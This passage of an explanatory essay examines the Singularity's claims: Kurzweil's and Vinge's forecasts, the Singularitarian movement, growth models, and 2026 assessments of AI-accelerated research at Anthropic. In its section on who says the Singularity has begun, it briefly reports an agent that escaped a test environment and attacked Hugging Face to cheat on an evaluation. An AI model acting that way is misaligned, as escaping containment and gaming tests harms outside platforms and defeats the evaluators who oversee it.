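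In the 2005 version, the merger happens through nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Billions of them would enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. Kurzweil expected the machine part of a person's intelligence to at least double every year from then on, while the biological part stayed the same. If the machine part began at a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it would match the brain after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty.

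Kurzweil concludes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will have grown out of human civilisation. This is partly a matter of wording, since a person whose mind is 99.9% machine could equally be called a machine with a small human part. He expects superhuman intelligences to look after people who decline to merge with machines, which would take a trivial fraction of those intelligences' thinking.

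Kurzweil's merger also depends on AI. He told Big Think that the fifth epoch requires machine intelligence equal to ours, as well as the nanotechnology to put it inside our bodies and brains.

### What changed in the sequel

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil restated the six epochs and kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He placed humanity in the fourth epoch and expected the fifth to begin once a machine passes the Turing test. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) found that his tone and expectations had changed little in twenty years.

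In 2005 he defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In 2024 he instead used the word for the merger itself, in which people connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. He predicted that this connection would come in the 2030s and expand human intelligence millions of times by 2045.

Kurzweil has also pushed back some of his dates for new technology. In 2005 he expected that in the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. According to Nautilus, he now expects people to master placing individual atoms in the 2030s, with medical nanobots following within a decade.

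He maintains that progress is on schedule, but his own figures for computing suggest otherwise. In 2005 he put the doubling time of computing power per dollar at about a year and expected it to shrink. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000 in eighteen years. In the sequel he reports an increase of about 11,200 times, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. That growth is still enormous, but it is less than a twentieth of what annual doubling would have produced. He kept the 2045 date anyway, which suggests that it never depended much on the computing trend he used to support it.

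### Teams and networks

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for raising human intelligence with tools and interfaces. He thought this was a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He pointed out that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get a top score on any written intelligence test.

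He recommended several projects that needed no surgery, including software that let a person's intuition guide a machine's calculations and chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer. Kasparov played the first well-known match with such teams in 1998. For some years a good player with a program could beat the program alone, but the person had less to contribute as programs improved.

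The same problem appears outside chess. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments tested single decisions rather than long projects, so they may understate what a skilled user can do with a modern AI system. But they suggest that teamwork amplifies intelligence less as machines overtake people, unless the person learns when not to intervene.

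Vinge thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list. He saw a kind of group mind in the online forums where administrators helped one another keep computer systems running. Such a network requires only good connections and many users, and the Internet now has billions of users. It has made groups of people more capable, but it is harder to judge whether it could ever "wake up," because Vinge gave no test for distinguishing a superhuman network from a large number of people who communicate well.

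### Brain implants

A direct connection to the brain is more demanding. Vinge estimated that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to people disabled by a stroke, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. A link that fast would require a detailed understanding of how the brain processes vision and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Vinge thought that adding a new channel to the brain would be far harder than using an existing one. He suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them.

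Companies and hospitals have made progress with implants for patients. In March 2026, Chinese regulators approved a device that reads brain signals and moves an air-powered glove, which lets some people with spinal injuries grasp objects. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade report, calls it the first invasive brain–computer interface approved for sale anywhere. By November, doctors had written twelve commercial prescriptions for it, and about 120 people in China had lived with an implant of some kind for more than a month. Among foreign companies, Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, and Synchron reported ten patients in November 2025.

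*Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the leading companies are moving from small feasibility studies to the larger trials that regulators require. One stroke patient has used a single implant both to help him recover movement and to control a computer by thought. Long-term safety is still uncertain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) notes that patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that follow-up is incomplete.

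These devices restore abilities that patients have lost. A healthy person can already exchange information with a computer quickly using eyes and fingers, so an implant would have to work much better than those to justify brain surgery. Kurzweil points out that someone who controls a computer by thought still has to look things up on it. He wants the answer to come to mind without a search, which no current implant makes possible.

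### Biological enhancement

Biologists could also try to improve the brain without computers. Yudkowsky's term "neurohack" covered genetic engineering, additional brain tissue and neurosurgery, as well as brain–computer interfaces. Genetic methods require scientists to know which of thousands of small genetic differences affect intelligence, and to select or change them safely.

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can buy. By 2025 American companies were selling estimates of embryos' future IQ to couples using IVF, but the benefit is small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo, with wide uncertainty for any particular child. Better genetic data should raise that figure, but at 2.5 points per 25-year generation, a century of selection would add only ten points.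 Editing many genes at once might do far more, but nobody has shown that it is safe in human embryos.

Enhancement by this route is therefore slower than by the others. A company can release a new AI model within months, while a child born in 2026 won't be doing research until about 2050, after the date Kurzweil gives for the Singularity.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or "uploading", means copying a particular brain's structure into a computer in enough detail for the computer to think as that person does. It would produce a machine mind without requiring its designers to understand intelligence well enough to build one from scratch. According to the FAQ compiled by Hibbert and colleagues, if the connections between neurons hold a person's memories, beliefs and personality, a model that reproduces those connections and changes them as a brain does should have the same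 personality. The model might also run hundreds or thousands of times faster than the brain.

This requires a very detailed scan, a computer powerful enough to run the model, and knowledge of how each kind of neuron behaves. The scan is a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample.

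A wiring diagram is also not enough to simulate a brain. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and decades later they were still trying to produce a simulation that behaves like the whole animal. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the next or how those effects change with experience. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works. Scientists still do not have that understanding, and AI has advanced without it.

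Emulation also raises the question of who would survive it. A scan that left the original brain intact would create a second person with the same memories. Some Extropians hoped to avoid this by replacing neurons one at a time with tiny computers, so that consciousness would never be interrupted or duplicated. The FAQ's answer on nanotechnology gave a guess of 20 or 25 years for the necessary tools to arrive, but that time has passed and nobody can replace neurons this way.

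Vinge doubted that the self would survive for long even after a successful transition. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had once been.

### From believer to activist

"Singularitarian" originally meant someone who accepted a forecast. In the glossary he posted in 2001, Yudkowsky credits the word to the Extropian Mark Plus, who used it in 1991 for a person who "believes the concept of a Singularity". The Extropians defined the Singularity as the time when progress is fastest. This definition implied no duty to act and did not specify who would benefit.

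In 2000, Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* made "Singularitarian" a word for activists. Around the same time, he began to worry that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligent machine benevolent, and he turned to "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is both able and willing to benefit people.

Later writers loosened the term again. Kurzweil defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, points out that this definition does not commit anyone to Yudkowsky's principles. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* applies the word to a set of views about the possible arrival of AGI. So people who call themselves Singularitarians may be making a prediction, joining a cause or describing an outlook.

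### Expecting the Singularity and wanting it

Vinge expected the Singularity but was not sure he wanted it. He thought it could lead to human extinction or worse, such as human-like minds being kept as specialised components of larger ones. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI, since people would take part in it, but after reviewing his proposals he was sure only that they gave humanity more options. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and would keep aggressive instincts that a newly designed mind might lack.

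Max More welcomed a Singularity but did not regard it as inevitable. He thought war, biological weapons or a cultural reaction against change might prevent it. Kurzweil replied that progress flows around such obstacles, like a river around stones.

Yudkowsky has changed his position the most. He was an activist who wanted to hasten the Singularity in 2000, but he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He still believes that machines could far surpass people, but he has changed his view of what would follow and therefore of what people should do.

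### Is it a religion?

Many critics have noticed that the Singularity resembles the end of the world in Christian belief. In both, a transformation is coming soon, it will defeat death, and those who understand it can prepare. Yudkowsky complained about the label "geek religion", and the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod popularised the phrase "the rapture for nerds". The journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he compared his astonishment at Yudkowsky's beliefs to what he feels about a leading geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus.

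More had raised the problem from inside the movement. He warned that people are readily drawn to any promise of salvation, and especially to the Singularity if they think of it as inevitable, tied to a date and brought about by others. He knew supporters of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil suggested that people might long for salvation precisely so that they would anticipate the Singularity. That answer seems more likely to encourage the comparison than to end it.

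Yudkowsky also rejected passivity. When a paper on the politics of transhumanism likened the Singularity to the Second Coming because neither required collective action, he asked what his institute was doing, "knitting sweaters?" According to earlier versions of the Alignment Forum's entry on singularitarianism, the movement requires no mystical beliefs and does not threaten unbelievers with punishment.

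A more basic reply is that resembling a religion would not make the movement's predictions false. People also described nuclear war in apocalyptic language, even though the bombs were real. The strength of Good's argument about machines that design machines does not depend on whether the person repeating it hopes to live forever.

The comparison is still a useful warning that people who badly want a prediction to be true tend to examine it less carefully, so their confidence should count for less. The warning applies more to Kurzweil, who offers a date, an end to ageing and a process nobody can stop, than to Vinge, who feared much of what he predicted.

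### Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that seven movements share members, funders and ideas, and that together they have driven the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, rationalists try to reason with fewer biases, effective altruists look for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

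They trace the family back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that the promise of a future utopia now helps companies excuse present harms, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They also object to AGI on engineering grounds. Engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but nobody can specify all the conditions under which a system meant to do everything should work safely. They recommend building narrower systems instead.

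Defenders object to how the bundle groups people and treats their ideas. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that morally repugnant thought experiments are not unique to effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists, since academic philosophers routinely use them to find cases where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles. The bundle also groups Kurzweil, who wants to merge with superintelligent machines, with Yudkowsky, who wants to stop anyone from building them.

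Neither the history of eugenics nor the resemblance to religion can show that superintelligence is impossible. The history is more relevant to what people should do, particularly now that companies sell predictions of embryos' intelligence. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that history and would apply equally to an AGI built by people who had never heard of transhumanism.

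## Which of the claims can be true without the others?

Many transhumanists accept the five claims about the Singularity together, but the arguments for them are separate. Several authors have described futures in which only some of the claims are true. How well the claims fit together also depends on how strongly people state them.

### Why the strong claims conflict

In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of his three schools support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, people are more likely to create minds smarter than their own. Such minds could then improve technology further, including the technology they run on, which would make the world very strange.

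The strong claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This person assumes that people can predict what superhuman minds will do, contrary to the strong claim about a prediction horizon, and that such minds will not change the pace of progress, contrary to the strong claim about an intelligence explosion.

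The second disagreement can shift forecasts by decades. Suppose computing power doubles every two years until machines take over the research in 2045. On the smooth curve, 27 more doublings follow by 2099. If the first of these takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all 27 take less than four years, and the computers forecast for 2099 arrive before 2049.

The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the strong horizon claim. The explosion claim is that superhuman minds will go on improving themselves until physical limits stop them, and people cannot know this if they can know nothing about what such minds will do.

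Once machines do research, progress could stay smoothly exponential only if the returns to research (r) stayed very close to 1, so that the machines' extra work just offset the growing difficulty. Kurzweil's extension of his curves from human-level AI in 2029 to the Singularity in 2045 depends on something close to this balance. Such a balance would be quite a coincidence, because estimates of r for AI research range from well below 1 to well above it.

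### Acceleration without AGI

Acceleration has already happened without AGI. World population and output grew at rising percentage rates over thousands of years.

Growth could explode even if machines do only part of what people do. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy in which new ideas raise output, people save some of the output as capital, and capital does some of the research. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research. Suppose that 1% more ideas directly adds 0.75% to output. The capital stock eventually grows by 1.5%, which in turn eventually leads to 1.5% more ideas. Each round produces a larger percentage increase in ideas than the one before, so output heads towards infinity at a definite date. If 1% more ideas directly added only 0.4% to output, the first round would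 lead to only 0.8% more ideas, and growth would not explode.

As in Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how well machines can substitute for other inputs, in this case people. Aghion and colleagues find that if machines are poor substitutes, growth rates do not explode until machines can do everything. An economy can therefore accelerate without AGI, but whether it could keep accelerating depends on how essential the remaining human work is.

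### AGI without an intelligence explosion

If a company built a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can, and ran a million copies as researchers, that might still not be enough for an explosion. The economist Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Unlike a duplicate factory, which doubles the output of goods, a research team that repeats another team's work adds no new ideas. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

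Some work is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. If the job takes five rounds of testing and each round lasts a week, a million engineers would still need five weeks.

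Better tools can loosen this limit. For instance, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". The effect of automating research depends on how fast these tools improve.

| Speed at which parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research grows | An explosion, as in the usual models |
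| Faster than technology in general, but slower than the supply of research | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

In the last row, AGI arrives and no intelligence explosion follows. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

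An explosion could also fail because good ideas run out. Aghion and colleagues note that human researchers spend more and more time learning what others have discovered, and that a machine able to absorb far more knowledge might escape this problem. The machine would still face a shortage of easy discoveries.

Even without an explosion, AGI could transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Aghion and colleagues give a formula for growth in an economy where machines do all the work of producing goods. Leaving out depreciation, the growth rate is g + sA, where g is the rate of technical progress, s the share of output saved, and A the output from each unit of capital. If g is 2% a year, s is 20% and A starts at 0.25, the economy initially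 grows by 7% a year. Technical progress stays at 2% a year, but growth keeps rising, to 12% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and to 22% after 70 years. Fully automating production would take capable robots as well as AGI, however, because some of the work is physical.

### An explosion that starts before AGI

The feedback could begin with systems that are good at AI research and little else, since Eth and Davidson's model for Forethought needs only AI that can do a company's research.

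The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also puts research ability before general ability. In the model, AI first becomes able to do all of a company's coding, then also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human researchers obsolete. The intelligence explosion starts at that point, before AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work. The modellers warn that their translation of research skill into general ability is very rough, so the order is partly an assumption.

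AI companies also give dates for automated research without mentioning AGI. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI research would need no people by the end of 2028. Both work for companies that benefit from such expectations.

Growth might take off even with very little automation in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this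 conclusion as long as automation spreads fast enough. That condition weakens the case for an explosion without AGI, because machines that keep taking over the remaining tasks will eventually be able to do nearly all of them.

AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion to start. A long explosion would probably produce AGI, since automated researchers could work on whatever abilities were still missing. This might be slow, because some skills may take years of practice outside a data centre.

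### Many services and no general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that the most direct route to an intelligence explosion does not include a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a particular kind of task. One might translate, another might design aircraft, and others would develop new services on request. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that the "C" of "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

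Drexler argues that if AI automates all human tasks step by step, it will also automate AI research, which is made up of human tasks. The industry as a whole would then improve its own technology ever faster, even though no program rewrote itself. He thinks self-modifying general agents would be harder to build and could provide little that a full range of AI services could not.

A service can also be superhuman without being an agent that pursues goals in the world. For example, a translation system might use more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, because these help with difficult texts, but still only turn one text into another.

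Drexler's services could together do the full range of intellectual work, so he describes a world without AGI only if AGI has to be a single system. Developments since 2019 only partly fit his picture. Companies sell AI as a service and use teams of agents for research, but a single model such as GPT-6 Astra can program, do mathematics and attempt almost any other task given in words. Drexler accepted that advanced services could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

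### Superintelligence without an explosion

The feedback loop of AI self-improvement is separate from the speed at which superintelligence arrives, though people often use "intelligence explosion" to mean any sudden arrival. According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to superintelligence. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce leaps so large that self-improvement never becomes important.

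AI progress might accelerate slowly if it speeds up only as robots build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues suggest that progress would then start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. They still call this an intelligence explosion, but they use the term loosely enough to include a single large jump in the pace of AI progress, even if no further acceleration followed.

The AI Futures Project also sees a substantial chance of delay between automated coding and superintelligence. One of its modellers gives a 60% chance that superintelligence follows within three years, which leaves 40% for a longer wait or no superintelligence at all. In some of the model's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls, and superintelligence arrives only after companies have added more computing power.

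In Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, machine intelligence rises steadily without accelerating. Suppose that nearly everyone falls between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at 20 and gain one point a year. For 75 years they are below almost everyone, and their progress is hardly noticed because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own. Machines then pass through the human range in ten years. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". To people the change would look like an explosion, although machines were still gaining one point a year.

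Machines that had just overtaken the most intelligent people would not yet be superintelligent. At one point a year, they would need another 50 years to exceed those people by five times the width of the human range. A steady pace is also harder to believe once machines do the research. It would require that more intelligent machines make no faster progress, perhaps because the problems get harder at exactly the rate the machines improve. Sandberg's model is therefore more convincing about how machines could overtake people than about how they would progress afterwards.

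Economic growth could also stay modest even with superintelligence. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics leaves them limited room to improve further. If physical tasks are essential, a machine that did all mental work perfectly would transform growth only by finding much better ways to do the physical work.

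### A prediction horizon without superhuman minds

Prediction can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust to each other. For some parameter values, prices become chaotic, and small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If an error of 0.1% doubles every month, it exceeds 100% after ten months, and the forecast is then useless. Ordinary traders could produce this limit on prediction without AI.

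Superhuman minds could also arrive without making the future wholly unpredictable, since people could still use physical limits, known goals and rough probabilities.

### The claims pair by pair

Each row of the table assumes that one claim is true and shows what follows for the others.

| If this is true | Accelerating change | AGI | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | Prediction horizon |
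|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | – | Likelier | Slightly likelier | Likelier | Neither |
| AGI | Likelier | – | Likelier | Likelier | Neither |
| Intelligence explosion | Implied for AI, likelier for other technology | Likelier | – | Likelier | Likelier |
| Superintelligence | Likelier | Implied if it is a machine, otherwise likelier | Likelier | – | Likelier |
| Prediction horizon | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | – |

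Only two of the twenty entries are implications, and both are conditional. An intelligence explosion is by definition acceleration in AI if its steps do not shrink as they get faster, but the acceleration need not spread to transport or medicine. A superintelligence would be AGI if it were a machine, because it could do the full range of intellectual work, though it need not have passed through a stage of only equalling people. A superintelligent human, or a network of people and computers, would not be AGI but could probably build it.

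A general acceleration of technological progress would make an intelligence explosion only slightly more likely. It would bring more money and better tools to AI research, but it would not show that machines can keep making better machines at an increasing rate.

The last row shows no support for the other claims because the prediction horizon is conditional. It concerns what people could foresee if superhuman minds arrived, so someone could accept it while believing that nobody will ever create one. Yudkowsky's core claim for the event horizon school also includes the prediction that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which needs its own evidence.

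### Five steps at 80%

A story that combines all five claims is less likely to be true than any one of them, because each added claim could be wrong. It can still sound more convincing, because each event seems to lead naturally to the next. Suppose the first claim has an 80% chance of being true, and each later one has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones are true. The chance that every claim so far is true then falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%, so someone who finds each step this likely should think the whole story is probably false.

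*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies this method to AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It lists the steps it treats as necessary and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. These probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is easy to use the wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Passing the early stages had shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so he was also more likely to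 pass the later ones.

Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes and avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account and found no likely alternative routes. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large prediction tournament used the method all the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is reliable if each stage is necessary and each probability assumes success in all the earlier ones.

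The Singularity claims are far from independent. If better AI makes AI research much easier, then AGI, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence all become more likely. Suppose each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is about 33% if they are independent, but 80% if they are either all true or all false.

The probability of a single claim also depends on the other ways it could come true. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance, an explosion has an 80% chance given AGI, and superintelligence has an 80% chance given both. The probability of reaching superintelligence by that route is 51%. If superintelligence also has a 50% chance when AGI arrives without an explosion, and a 10% chance when AGI never arrives, its total probability rises to about 61%.

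## Has the Singularity begun?

Calculations of the Singularity's probability treat it as a future event, but in 2026 several technology company leaders declared that it had already started. They used the word in different senses, so evidence for one leader's statement may be irrelevant to another's.

### Who has said so

Sam Altman made the claim first, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He pointed out that AI was already helping people build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting its own code unaided. He expected each wonder to become routine before the next arrived.

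Sam Altman was blunter on a podcast in July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that he said this days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk had said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and he repeated it in July in reply to a post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face attack.

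Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that the singularity had begun on 1 January and that they had been running the company on that basis ever since. Primack and Lawler (2026) reported the letter on 19 August in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. According to 林 (2026), in *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略*, the company uses "singularity" to mean a very large turning point in long-run trends, such as a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies.

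Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had begun that year. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Clark used a definition he attributed to Vinge, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

Altman's 2025 essay is mainly about self-improvement, Clark's statement is about the pace of science, and Stripe's is about business. None of them requires a superintelligent machine to exist already.

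### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

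Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
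| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The estimated pace of progress is 1.9 times the old one, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include, and METR found that most alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

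METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it is, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of publicly available models are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

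Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up.

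METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR admitted it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

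### Is AI the cause?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, a company now moving at twice its old pace would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

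The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, gives a good rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the rate a second time, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally were, but each company's rate seems to have doubled only once.

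This explanation fits the public scores as well as METR's does. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted. Future scores should help tell the two apart, because a single improvement in training would raise the pace once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research could raise it again.

Part of the change may have been a single leap. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways, and found that a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump plus a smaller acceleration would still be evidence of faster progress, though weaker evidence of feedback.

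### How much faster do the researchers work?

Anthropic has published its own figures on automated research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

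Engineers were also merging eight times as much code per person as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026) argues in a note for METR that the increase still implies a large gain, though some colleagues disagree. Kwa reasons that if the new code is as good as the old and standard economic models apply, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output.

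Staff give much higher estimates of their own speed-up. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Researchers had doubted earlier claims of this kind. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing, and cited research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

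Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, nevertheless thinks a tenfold gain is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
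2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not sped up, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary gain is higher by now, perhaps about ten times.

The result is close to the 12 times in the staff polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that this agreement means less than it seems to. The second step is especially sensitive to how much of the effort behind new algorithms is researchers' work. If that share were two-thirds, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5. If it were a third, the range would be 8 to 27.

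### Why twice as fast is not a runaway

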